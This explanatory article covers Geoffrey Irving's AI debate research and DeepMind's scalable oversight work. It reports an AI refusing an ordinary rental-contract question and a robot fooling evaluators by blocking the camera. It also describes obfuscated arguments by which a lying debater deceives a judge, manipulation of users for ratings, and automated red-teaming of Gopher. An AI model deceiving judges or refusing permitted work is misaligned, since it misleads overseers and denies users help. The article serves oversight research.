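# Geoffrey Irving's AI debate research and the origins of Google DeepMind's Amplified Oversight team

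## How is debate meant to let people supervise AI whose answers they cannot check?

Debate is a proposed method of training AI systems. Two systems argue over a question before a judge who knows less or reasons less well than they do, and the judge's verdict decides which system earns the training reward. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in May 2018, when all three worked at OpenAI. Irving later brought the method to DeepMind, and Google DeepMind's Amplified Oversight team works on it today. The wider field is called scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI on tasks too hard for people to check unaided.

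Debate starts from a weakness in how people already train AI, which is that the AI can learn to fool the people judging it. For many tasks nobody can easily write down a rule for success, so developers ask people to judge instead. In 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip this way. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip, a program worked out a reward function that fitted those choices, and the robot practised against that function. This took about 900 choices and less than an hour of the person's time. But OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) also describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object and instead fooled the evaluators by putting its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

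The researchers fixed that problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. They could do this because they knew what a real grasp looks like. Nobody has the same advantage when a system proposes economic policy or guards a large computer network. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, called such tasks "beyond human scale", meaning that one person can neither perform them nor take in enough to judge how well an AI performs them. A developer could wait several years to see whether the economy grew, but that is a very slow signal to train on. Faster signals have their own problems, since an AI rewarded for user satisfaction may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Irving (2019) graphed this concern in *Safety at OpenAI*, a set of lecture slides from the following spring. The reward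 that people predict tracks the reward a system really deserves up to human level, but beyond that the two may diverge.

### From amplification to debate

Christiano had already proposed one approach to this problem, called amplification. A person breaks a question that is too hard into easier subquestions, puts those to copies of an AI, and combines the replies. To compare two designs for a public transit system, the person might ask separately about usefulness, cost and risk, and break cost down further into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. The person with several copies should do at least slightly better than one copy alone, so developers train the AI to imitate the combined answer and use copies of the improved AI in the next round. If all goes well, the AI will eventually approximate a vast team of copies of the person.

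Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the person. The AI learned almost as quickly as one trained on the right answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved questions. The researchers acknowledged that these experiments could not show whether people can split up messy real questions.

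Irving, Christiano and Amodei wrote in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that they found debate while trying to understand amplification better. Irving gave a fuller history on the Future of Life Institute podcast *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). He had worried that breaking questions down so much would be inefficient, and that less safe methods would win out. He had also toyed with training one module to answer, another to explain the answer, and another to explain the explanation, but this seemed ridiculous and had no clear end. Then DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo became very strong by searching through moves and countermoves. If the second module looked for flaws in the answer, and the third for flaws in that criticism, the chain of modules became a two-player game, which machine learning was already very good at.

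### The rules

The basic game has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive the question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge looks at the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. One side's win is the other side's loss, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge follows plain-language instructions, such as to pick the debater that said the most useful true thing. One network can play both sides and improve by playing against itself, as Go programs do. Because people's time is expensive, another model can learn to predict their verdicts and then judge most of the training games.

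Debate depends on a claim by Irving and his two colleagues: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If they are right, a liar will usually lose to an opponent who exposes the lie, so training should push both debaters towards honesty. Otherwise, the same training would produce skilled liars. The researchers considered this an empirical question whose answer might vary by setting, and offered a small experiment with images of digits as early evidence.

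Unlike opponents in a courtroom or debating club, the debaters do not have to defend assigned sides. Both may give the same answer and compete over who explains it better or catches what the other missed. Irving and colleagues chose this design because they did not want to reward any system specifically for fooling people. They also considered rewarding both debaters whenever both seemed honest, but rejected the idea because nobody has a definition of honesty to check against, so the two could agree on a consistent set of lies. The game's only safeguard is that each debater can gain from the other's mistakes.

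Their main example is a question about where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, says Alaska. The other, Bob, says Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would choose Bob. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. This favours Alaska until Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate goes on until one side sees no way to change the judge's mind again and resigns. It does not stop when the judge feels sure, because the judge could already have felt sure of the wrong answer earlier in the debate.

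The debate leaves out many considerations, including Bali's beaches, Alaska's pleasant summers and the whole case for Hawaii. A full comparison would be a tree with a branch for every possible reply to every statement. If a debater had just ten things to say at each turn, a six-turn debate could run a million different ways, and the judge reads only one of them. That one can stand for the rest because the debaters choose what to say and each wants to win. If Alice had a stronger objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it. When her best objection fails, the judge has reason to discount the ones she passed over. Similarly, an amateur who could never work out the best move in a Go position can watch two professionals play from it and count the score at the end.

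For this to work, each debater must state its answer before the argument begins and not change it afterwards, a rule called precommitment. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she should have lost, because Bob's answer had already beaten her original one.

After training, a user can ask a question and accept the system's opening answer without holding a debate. The theory is that the system learned to open with answers it could defend. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that, as more cautious options, the system could run a thousand simulated debates on the question to make its answer more reliable, or the user could judge a few debates to see the reasons for the answer.

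### From P to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory it takes to solve them, to study which problems a limited judge could settle through debate if everyone played perfectly. They replaced the human judge with a program H that reads some text and returns true or false. H must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

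With no debaters, H has to answer the question *q* alone. The problems H can solve this way make up the class P, and the corresponding kind of machine learning is training an AI to imitate answers that people can give themselves. With one AI, H checks a solution *x* that the AI proposes. The answer to *q* is yes if some *x* passes the check, written ∃*x* H(*q*, *x*), where ∃ means "there is". This gives the class NP, problems whose solutions are easy to verify even when they are hard to find. Sudoku is an everyday example, and the backflip is another.

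With an opponent, the formula becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*), which means that Alice has a statement *x* that survives every reply *y* Bob could make. The vacation question has this form if the judge can rank any two destinations, because Alice can be sure of winning only if she names a place that no rival beats. Each further round adds another quantifier, and a debate with a fixed number of rounds *n* reaches the *n*th level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with an amount of memory that grows polynomially, however long the computation takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns, as well as running a simulation for an exponential number of steps, provided that a description of each moment stays small.

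Theorem 1 in the 2018 paper puts this formally. For any problem *L* in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many steps, solves *L*. The proof takes two lines. By a standard textbook result, one can choose H and a polynomial number of steps *n* so that *q* is a yes-instance of *L* exactly when

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … H(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

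is true. Let Alice choose the statement at every ∃ and Bob at every ∀. The formula then says that Alice has a winning strategy, so under optimal play she wins exactly when the answer is yes. The difficult mathematics is all in the textbook result. What the researchers added was the observation that this old formula describes an argument in front of a judge.

Suppose the question is how many primes have up to *n* bits. There are 2ⁿ numbers of that size, and even the best exact counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes time that grows roughly as 2 to the power *n*/2. In a debate, Alice states the total and how it divides between the lower and upper halves of the range. Bob picks the half he says is wrong, Alice divides that half in the same way, and they continue until they reach a single number, which a computer can quickly test.

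Take the primes below 16. There are six of them (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and Alice claims seven.

| Numbers in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides her count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 8–11, 1 in 12–15 |
| 8 to 11 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 8–9, 1 in 10–11 |
| 8 to 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 for 8, 1 for 9 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | none: the judge tests 9 |

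At every level, Alice's two parts must add up to the count she has just defended, so at least one part must be too high, and Bob challenges that part. After four challenges, Alice is left claiming that 9 is prime. The judge, who until then has only added small numbers, finds that 9 is 3 times 3 and gives Bob the win. Alice could have hidden the false prime elsewhere, but Bob would have traced it there. If she had said six, every count she gave afterwards could also have been true and Bob would have had nothing to attack, so her best opening is the truth. For numbers of up to 64 bits, the judge would need 64 such rounds instead of about 18 billion billion separate tests.

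The judge may not have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that every problem in PSPACE has a debate in which the number of bits the judge inspects grows only as the logarithm of the question's length.

### How close amplification comes

Amplification would handle the primes by splitting the problem in half and working through both halves, then doing the same with each half. Carried out in full, this takes sixteen tests, while the debate needed only one. In theory the two schemes are still equally powerful, because recursion to a polynomial depth is another way of defining PSPACE. Irving later described both in an online comment as ways to evaluate a huge computation faster without taking every branch.

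Debate and amplification differ in who splits a question into parts. In amplification's standard form, a person does this and may never think of the question that matters. Irving's example for the Future of Life Institute was a well-known experiment in which employers called back applicants with white-sounding names more often than applicants with Black-sounding names and identical résumés. Someone who breaks "is this a good candidate?" into parts may never ask whether the name is swaying them, but a debater who could win by pointing it out might do so. Debate can also settle some questions in fewer steps. Two turns can settle the vacation question, while an amplification tree has to get deeper as the list of destinations grows.

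Christiano and colleagues pointed out an advantage of amplification over debate: an independent copy of the AI answers each subquestion, whereas in a debate the answer comes from a debater trained to defend a particular conclusion. The range of questions a short debate can settle also depends on the debaters' skill, so debate is liable to fail if they are weaker than the theory assumes.

### What the theorem takes for granted

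Irving and colleagues described their complexity results as "analogies only" and did not expect any practical system to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem answers the objection that a weak judge could never, even in principle, oversee much stronger systems. But it shows little about whether real networks and real people can do this, partly because it assumes that the judge, H, never makes a mistake. Experiments are needed to test whether human judges come close enough to that.

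The theory also assumes that the debaters never make mistakes. Irving's favourite illustration was a debate about black swans, in which Alice says there are none because Bob would otherwise have found one. Her argument is sound if Bob is all-powerful, but a real Bob may just be bad at finding swans. Irving doubted that matching Alice against an equally strong copy of herself would be enough, because some counterexamples exist but are hard to find. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) eased part of the requirement by setting out games in which the honest side keeps its advantage with limited computation. But in August 2026 Irving, by then chief scientist of the alignment research organisation Resolution, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that models still lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial argument. He also said that no oversight method in use definitely works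 at scale, even in a toy mathematical model of superintelligence.

The halving method that exposes a false prime count also exposes a false simulation, provided each step has only one correct outcome. If the steps involve randomness, Alice can choose outcomes that suit her. She could report a hundred coin tosses that all came up heads, and Bob could challenge any single toss and find nothing odd about it, though the whole run has odds of about one in 10³⁰. The theorem holds again if the debaters fix the random numbers in advance, but Irving and colleagues thought that real systems would probably be unable to learn such a game, and they left the problem open. Halving is also awkward for averages, since settling the average height of everyone on Earth this way takes about 33 rounds. Irving's shortcut was to pick a person at random and penalise Alice by the square of the difference between her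 answer and that person's height, so that her best move is to state the true mean. He had no satisfactory version for hunches such as "it feels like rain tomorrow", which ordinary machine learning handles well.

Optimal play in debate may be honest, but no trained system will play optimally. Irving and colleagues hoped that nearly optimal play would be honest too, but admitted that this was far from a solid argument. They also thought training could cycle. Both debaters learn to be honest and to spot lies, then forget how to spot them because neither is lying, and one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. Training against older versions of the opponent sometimes prevents this. The first AlphaGo did this and its successors worked without it, but no theory explained why such training should stabilize.

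The last worry was that debate could lose out to less safe methods that use less computation. A network that has to argue as well as answer may need more capacity than one that only answers, and OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post that announced the paper, conceded that debaters use more computation. The researchers replied that looking for holes in one's own position is a good way to think, so the training might make up for the extra computation, and that an answer no system can explain may be too dangerous to use. If debate still turned out slower, they thought most of the benefits of powerful AI would remain, as long as the delay was acceptable.

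## How good does the judge have to be?

Theorem 1 assumes a judge that never makes mistakes. To test debate with an error-prone judge, Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only four or six of its pixels.

### Debating a digit

The researchers first trained the judge by showing it a few random pixels from the pen stroke and telling it the right digit. It learned to identify 48.2% of digits from four pixels and 59.4% from six. They then froze the judge and started the debates. Each debater names a digit, and one of them has to lie. The debaters take turns revealing one pixel of the stroke until they reach the pixel limit. The judge then scores only the two named digits, and the debater whose digit scores higher wins.

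Both debaters picked their pixels with a search procedure like AlphaGo's, not a trained model. The search tried 10,000 continuations before each move and ran the judge on every one. For each image, the program played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies. If the liar won any of these games, the image counted as a loss for the honest side.

| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Honest side wins, no precommitment | Honest side wins, precommitment |
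|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

These figures average the games in which the honest side moved first and second. Moving second helped, especially without precommitment. In four-pixel games without precommitment, the honest side won 68.4% when it moved second and 51.0% when it moved first. The precommitment figures also average three runs of each lie, because a liar with nine attempts can win one through noise in the search. Without that averaging, these figures fall slightly, to 83.8% and 87.7%.

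Precommitment matters so much because it leaves the honest debater only one wrong answer to rule out. If the digit is a 5 and the liar has named 8, the honest debater only needs to show pixels that look more like a 5 than an 8. Without precommitment, the judge chooses among all ten digits and the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong one. The liar can push towards 8 after one move and towards 3 after another, so the honest debater has to rule out nine digits with the same few pixels. Irving and colleagues regarded the version with precommitment as closer to the debate they had in mind, but the version without it is the fairer comparison with the judge alone, since the judge picks from ten digits in both cases. In that comparison, debate added 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 with six.

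Most successful lies were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to the rule that debaters could reveal only pixels from the stroke. Most of a 5 fits inside an 8, and the way to prove that it is not an 8 is to point to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, which the rule did not allow.

Even with precommitment, at least one lie beat the truth on 11% to 15% of the images, and a debater trained to win would learn to tell it. The experiment also left out most of what makes human judges difficult. The classifier was trained on labelled answers, which debate is supposed to do without, and it did not share people's biases. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not misreport a pixel's value, whereas almost anything a debater says in words can be false. The experiment used a search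 with full access to the judge instead of training debaters, so it did not show whether trained networks would find the honest strategy.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game in ordinary language. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is. The judge sees only the rectangles they draw on a blank background, plus one pixel that each debater may reveal. Alice, who is honest, might say that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob has to explain the green, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel that Bob cannot explain away.

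The honest player usually won, but the games were informal and produced no formal results. The researchers later noticed that a judge could ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. An honest person can describe the picture, while a human liar struggles to invent details that fast. An AI might not have that trouble, so results from games between people could be a poor guide to debates between AIs.

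### A threshold for judges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Amanda Askell, a colleague at OpenAI, considered how debate depends on its human judges. They expected debate to amplify a judge's qualities, good or bad. A judge who is biased but willing to change their mind could reach unbiased verdicts, because an honest debater can win by pointing out the bias. But if a judge likes having their prejudices confirmed, they would reward debaters for doing so, and training would make the debaters better at it. Debate might therefore work only if the judge is above some threshold of ability, and otherwise make things worse.

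They described this as intuition. The range between clear success and clear failure could be very wide, or the threshold could differ so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. In slides from April 2019, Irving called the threshold "mostly an educated guess", one that Christiano shared. Irving had tried to build a mathematical model of it but had not found a satisfactory one.

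The slides put humans close to the threshold and offered a historical explanation for what would otherwise be quite a coincidence. Life evolved slowly for about four billion years, and then humans took over the world in about 70,000. Perhaps they had just crossed some threshold of reasoning ability, and civilisation followed quickly. If debate needs the same ability, humans would be only a little above the threshold for debate too. But building a civilisation may take quite different abilities from seeing through a very skilled liar, so the two thresholds may not be the same. Irving also suggested measuring the safety margin by experiment. Researchers would choose a subject where they know the truth, reward successful lies more than successful honesty, and see how large the difference in reward has to be before honesty loses.

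One reason people might fall below the threshold is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's rebuttal may rest on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. In 2018, Irving and colleagues listed possible remedies, including training judges, giving more weight to the better ones and taking a majority vote. Voting only helps if each judge is right more often than wrong, and otherwise makes the verdicts worse. The psychology they cited was also inconclusive, since two studies found that time pressure affects belief bias and a third did not.

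### People in place of machines

No AI system in 2019 could hold a debate in ordinary language that was worth judging. Irving and Askell proposed not to wait, and to have people play the debaters as well as the judge. That would make it a pure social science experiment, which someone with no background in machine learning could run. But a useful task would have to meet several conditions:

- The experimenters know the right answer, while the judge does not and finds the wrong answer plausible.
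- The debaters know more than the judge.
- Neither debater can settle the question by writing out a complete proof within the length limit.
- The judge can check some facts. Nobody can usefully debate a coin toss that only the debaters saw.
- The liar does not give the game away through tone of voice, facial expression or hesitation.

Ideally the task would also be realistic and involve known biases. One idea was to repeat the résumé experiment with a few steps of debate, to see whether judges discriminate less once someone has pointed out the effect of the name. Some of the conditions conflict, because people who know enough to debate a hard subject often have little practice at lying. If the honest side wins only because its opponent lied badly, the result means little for AI. The experimenters would have to train good debaters before they could measure the judges, and might have to train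 them again for each new task.

Irving and Askell tried a few debates with experts in theoretical computer science and found how easily a debate can go wrong. One was about whether two classes of problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. BPP contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly if it may toss coins and occasionally make a mistake, so the question is roughly whether randomness makes computers fundamentally more powerful. The debaters prepared a transcript with little input from the layperson who was judging, who then misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding but did not know what the judge was thinking.

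In the next debate they let the judge ask questions throughout. The subject was how fast a quantum computer can solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding inputs that make a logical circuit output "true". The liar described a fast algorithm that does not exist. The honest debater could quote only one sentence from Wikipedia, and used it to show that a step of the algorithm broke a basic rule of quantum physics, that the probabilities of all outcomes must add up to one. The judge and several other people who read the transcript identified the liar. Irving and Askell offered this as an illustration rather than as data.

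Irving and Askell hoped that research could find, train or assemble "superjudges", much as the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had done with forecasters. Tetlock found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years, and brief training improved ordinary forecasters for a year or two. The plan depends heavily on whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another. If it doesn't, a good record on questions with known answers is weak evidence of how well someone would judge the questions for which people actually need debate. Irving and Askell also thought that aligning a very capable AI might take thousands or tens of thousands of people, making millions of short judgements in total.

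Few of those jobs appeared. A computational cognitive scientist with the right background later complained that readers had taken the article's title to mean that AI safety needed social scientists of every kind. The scientist estimated that there were zero to two openings a year, for people with roughly a doctorate in quantitative cognitive science who could program and run experiments on human subjects.

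### Debates about physics

OpenAI ran human debates in the second half of 2019. Irving hired the researcher Beth Barnes, who worked on them with him, Christiano and Long Ouyang. People who knew some physics debated problems from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky puzzles, in front of judges who did not know the answers. One puzzle was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one.

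The first judges were workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, who tended to rush. The team then brought in clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still did not work reliably. After that, the team stopped comparing averages and aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Team members, often playing the debaters themselves, looked for ways to cheat and changed the rules whenever they found one.

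Liars mostly won by ignoring questions, pretending not to understand them, or changing the subject whenever the honest side got close to the flaw. The team responded by splitting debates into rounds. Each side stated its claims separately, and the debaters picked one disputed claim for the next round. Whoever won the last and narrowest round won the debate.

This made it more tempting to use words with two meanings. In the prime-counting game, a liar could claim that there are five primes up to 10 (there are four) by saying that three lie between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. Each claim is true if "between" includes both ends, but then 5 counts twice. Whichever half the opponent challenges, the liar can pick the meaning that makes it true. The physics debaters did the same with "the iceberg", which only sometimes included the air inside it.

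The remedy was cross-examination. The system saves a copy of each debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of which claim was attacked afterward, so it cannot choose a meaning to protect that claim. If it says that "between 5 and 10" leaves out 5, the second claim is false. If it gives different answers at different times, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. In theory, this extends debate beyond PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. Human debaters can't be copied, so they had to go back to the earlier round and replay the debate whenever an answer seemed to have changed.

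Barnes described another rule in an interview with Filan (2021), who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP. When two physicists each insist that the other has made a mistake, a lay judge cannot tell which claim to look into. The debaters do know, so they get to choose, but they lose a small part of their score each time. An honest debater gets the points back on reaching the flaw, while a liar attacking a sound argument keeps losing points because there is no flaw to find.

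### Flaws that nobody can find

All these rules rely on the honest debater knowing where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often prevent this by making what they called an obfuscated argument. Such an argument is false but has so many hard parts that neither debater can find the flaw, even though both know the conclusion is wrong.

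Suppose such an argument has about a thousand steps and one of them is false. A debater who knows which one can steer the debate to it by halving the argument ten times, as Bob did with the primes. If the debater has to guess at every halving, they will reach it in only about one debate in a thousand. In the others, the liar wins because the debate ends on a correct step.

Barnes and Christiano illustrated this with RSA-2048, a number hundreds of digits long that is known to be the product of two large primes, though nobody has worked out which ones. The liar claims that it has no factors, and supports this by picking a number X and saying that there is no factor below X and none above X. At least one of these statements is false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one could find the factors, which nobody can do. The honest debater can instead offer a mathematical test that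 shows factors exist, with a proof that the test works. The liar replies that the proof must contain a mistake that is too well hidden to point out. The judge now has two long arguments, and each debater says the other's contains a mistake but cannot point to it.

A sensible judge would probably see through this particular case, because finding a mistake in a fairly short proof is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano were more worried by the physics puzzles, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying. To construct one, the liar starts with a wrong answer and looks for a relevant claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, but has about an even chance of being true anyway. The liar argues that this claim supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way, and so on many times. By the end, the argument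 contains several false claims somewhere, all of which sound like things an honest physicist might say.

Judges can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones are long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out part of an honest argument for one puzzle and had about 30 claims before they were halfway through. At the level where the judge would have to decide, the two sides' confidence differed by at most a few percentage points, such as 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a physics claim.

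The expert often has a good reason for suspicion but cannot put it in a form the judge can check. Barnes told Filan that in a mechanics debate she might find an argument fishy because arguments from energy are usually simpler than arguments from forces. That sense comes from solving many problems, and a layperson cannot verify it. Debate works best on knowledge that someone can set out step by step, which excludes much of what experts know and presumably much of what neural networks know.

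This undoes a good part of what Theorem 1 seemed to offer. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for errors or robust enough to survive a few. If the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, the class of problems that debate can settle shrinks from PSPACE or NEXP to MA, in which a checker uses random numbers to verify a proof of manageable length. Then the debaters might as well write out their whole proofs and have a model trained to imitate a human judge check every line.

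Irving had anticipated a version of this problem. The black-swan debate in the April 2019 slides involves the same difficulty, and Irving listed several possible fixes, such as learning from easier problems with known answers (which he marked "sketchy") or having the debaters argue about whether the flaw can be found at all. The list ended with "Something else?" Barnes and Christiano credited Irving and others with raising the general problem. They themselves discovered that people arguing in ordinary language could produce such cases frequently, and in a form that was hard to tell from honest argument.

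The evidence for this is thin. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that the trick works. They had written a number of these arguments and judged that a practised liar could get good at making them. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could spot the flaws, and all the examples came from physics. Barnes was pessimistic herself but did not think other people should necessarily be convinced.

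Nobody has since shown the worry was misplaced. A later protocol called prover-estimator debate avoids the problem only under an extra assumption about how stable the argument is. In 2026 Irving told 80,000 Hours that there was still no good solution, and that the problem could affect any method that uses AI to help supervise AI. Irving's examples were amplification and constitutional AI, in which a model criticises its own answers against a written set of principles.

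## What did Irving build at DeepMind?

Before turning to AI, Irving worked on computational physics and geometry, partly at the film studios Pixar and Weta Digital, and he has screen credits on *Ratatouille*, *WALL•E* and *Up*. He then co-led a group at Google Brain that trained neural networks to prove theorems, and later led OpenAI's Reflection team, one of four safety teams there in April 2019. The team's job was to learn what people want by asking them questions, and to get answers they would still endorse after thinking them over.

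Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019, according to his forum comments (*All of Geoffrey Irving's Comments + Replies*). He did not name the month, but it was probably late in the year, because he worked on OpenAI's physics debates, which ran in the second half.

DeepMind already had its own proposal for scalable oversight, called recursive reward modelling. Leike, Krueger and colleagues had published it in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), six months after the debate paper. It builds on the method that taught the robot to do a backflip, which learns a reward function, or reward model, from a person's feedback. That method works only while the person can judge the results. For harder tasks, the person first trains agents on easier ones, then uses them as assistants when judging the next agent, and repeats the process for progressively harder tasks. For instance,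 someone training an agent to design transit systems might first train another to estimate construction costs.

The proposal assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues admitted that judging the answer to a yes-or-no question may be no easier than producing it, but thought it would be easier if the person also asked for an explanation. In the April 2019 slides, Irving had grouped recursive reward modelling with amplification and debate as closely related ways for AI to help supervise AI. But the assistants in recursive reward modelling have no opponents, so if one learned to mislead the person it was helping, the basic scheme would not reward any other agent for pointing this out.

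### The Scalable Alignment Team

By May 2022, DeepMind had two teams working on the safety of future, more general AI. The Alignment Team ran many small projects and judged ideas mainly by reasoning about whether they could work on much stronger systems. Irving's Scalable Alignment Team picked a few promising ideas and tried to make them work on the strongest models available. This was slower, but the team learned more about how the ideas worked in practice.

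The team started from the usual way of building an AI agent, which is to train it on a large amount of text and then adjust it using human ratings. The raters might miss subtle errors. The agent might give a good answer for bad reasons that nobody can see, or behave well in training and badly somewhere else. The team's plan had three parts:

1. Help the people who supervise, by giving them expert advice and by having agents explain themselves, cite evidence and argue against their own mistakes.
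2. Make an agent's explanations match its real reasoning, either by having it reason in the open or with tools that show what is happening inside the network.
3. Search for failures that do not turn up in normal use, which is known as red teaming.

The team thought each part would fail without the others. If supervisors had help but the agent's explanations did not match its real reasoning, the agent could decide what to do and then make up a justification. If the explanations were accurate but supervisors had no help, they might face terabytes of reasoning, far more than anyone could read. Even with both help and accurate explanations, an agent could still fail in rare cases nobody had looked for. And red teaming would be little use if people could not tell which outputs were failures.

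The team used debate as its example of how to help supervisors, but now interpreted the idea loosely, as "agents should critique themselves". It expected the final method to differ from pure debate in many ways. The choice would depend partly on how easily a method could use better tools for looking inside networks, and partly on whether its explanations helped outside bodies oversee AI. This looser interpretation gave the team more freedom but weakened the link with the 2018 theory. A model can criticise its own answer without an opponent, precommitment or a judge who picks a winner, and Theorem 1 does not cover that case.

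The team also advertised for cognitive scientists, who did not need machine learning experience. They would run experiments on people alone, or the human side of experiments that also involved models, much as Irving and Askell had urged in 2019. In AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, a 2022 interview, he gave a practical reason for hiring them. Writing good instructions for raters had turned out to be a research task, and the instructions could be too long for anyone to memorise.

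### Pieces of a debate system

By 2022 DeepMind had Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). Irving told AXRP that the group's papers on language models were pieces of a future debate system.

Part of the work was searching for failures in language models. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used Gopher to write questions that might make a Gopher chatbot say something offensive. In the simplest version, they gave the question-writing model only the line "List of questions to ask someone: 1." and let it continue the list. The chatbot answered half a million of these questions, and a smaller model trained to recognise offensive text flagged 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7%.

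The researchers then trained the attacker with a reward for drawing out offensive replies, and its success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" When the researchers held the attacker closer to its original behaviour, its questions were about as varied and as effective as those written by paid human testers. In other tests, the chatbot gave out real phone numbers as its own, including those of hospitals, and repeated private information from its training data.

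Irving called this a very primitive form of the self-play in debate, since only the attacker was learning. He also argued that the model flagging the replies could wrongly flag many of them as long as it missed few real failures, because people could check whatever it flagged. That works for insults, which people recognise easily. To check a subtle flaw in an economic plan, they would need the help that the rest of the team's plan was supposed to provide.

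GopherCite, also from 2022, dealt with the checkable facts that a debate ultimately relies on. Few useful facts are already known to everyone, so Jacob Menick, Maja Trebacz, Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues, including Irving, trained a model to support its answers with quotations. It runs a Google search, reads a page, writes a short answer and copies a passage word for word. People judge whether the passage supports the answer, and the model learns from their judgements.

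Irving told AXRP that raters found 80% of the system's answers plausible and supported on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. On part of ELI5, whose questions call for longer explanations, raters found 67% of answers plausible and supported. That rose to 80% when the system used its reward model to select a third of the questions to skip.

A plausible answer with a real quotation behind it can still be false. Irving thought this was rare but had no estimate. Filan, the interviewer, raised the concern that the training might teach a model to find convincing evidence for whatever it had just said, which the GopherCite researchers had also mentioned. Irving replied that a single quotation was never meant to be enough. The plan was for later systems to offer several, and for an opponent to answer with its own.

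Another project tried to get more out of each human judgement. Asking one more person teaches a model very little if raters are evenly split on a matter of taste, but it is useful if the model has not yet learned what raters think. Adam Gleave and Irving trained several reward models and tried to use the disagreements between them to find cases of the second kind. The disagreement was only weakly related to the models' mistakes, and Irving described the paper as a partial negative result.

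Sparrow, a dialogue agent from 2022, learned from human judgements of its replies. Irving told 80,000 Hours that it mostly answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. After the team trained it on some poetry, it still avoided racism when answering questions, but it readily wrote racist poems. The interviewer suggested that a more capable model would not make this mistake. Irving replied that Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, had just refused to help with an ordinary question about a rental contract, as if the question were a cyberattack.

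### What was still missing

None of these systems held a debate. Irving told AXRP in 2022 that he had not yet built the full version, with long arguments over many rounds, and that it was still mostly uncertain whether it would work. He was fairly confident that future models would critique themselves in some way, but less sure about the details. Most of his work assumed that models would at least roughly try to explain themselves. He left a large part of the problem to other researchers, namely that models might instead ignore the debate game and deceive people.

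Irving had come to think that the 2018 game's rule keeping the judge silent was plainly wrong. He thought judges need to ask questions and say what they think so far, in case they have misunderstood, as the judge of the P and BPP debate had. He expected debaters to find out what the judge was thinking without being told to, because knowing this in time to change tactics would help them win.

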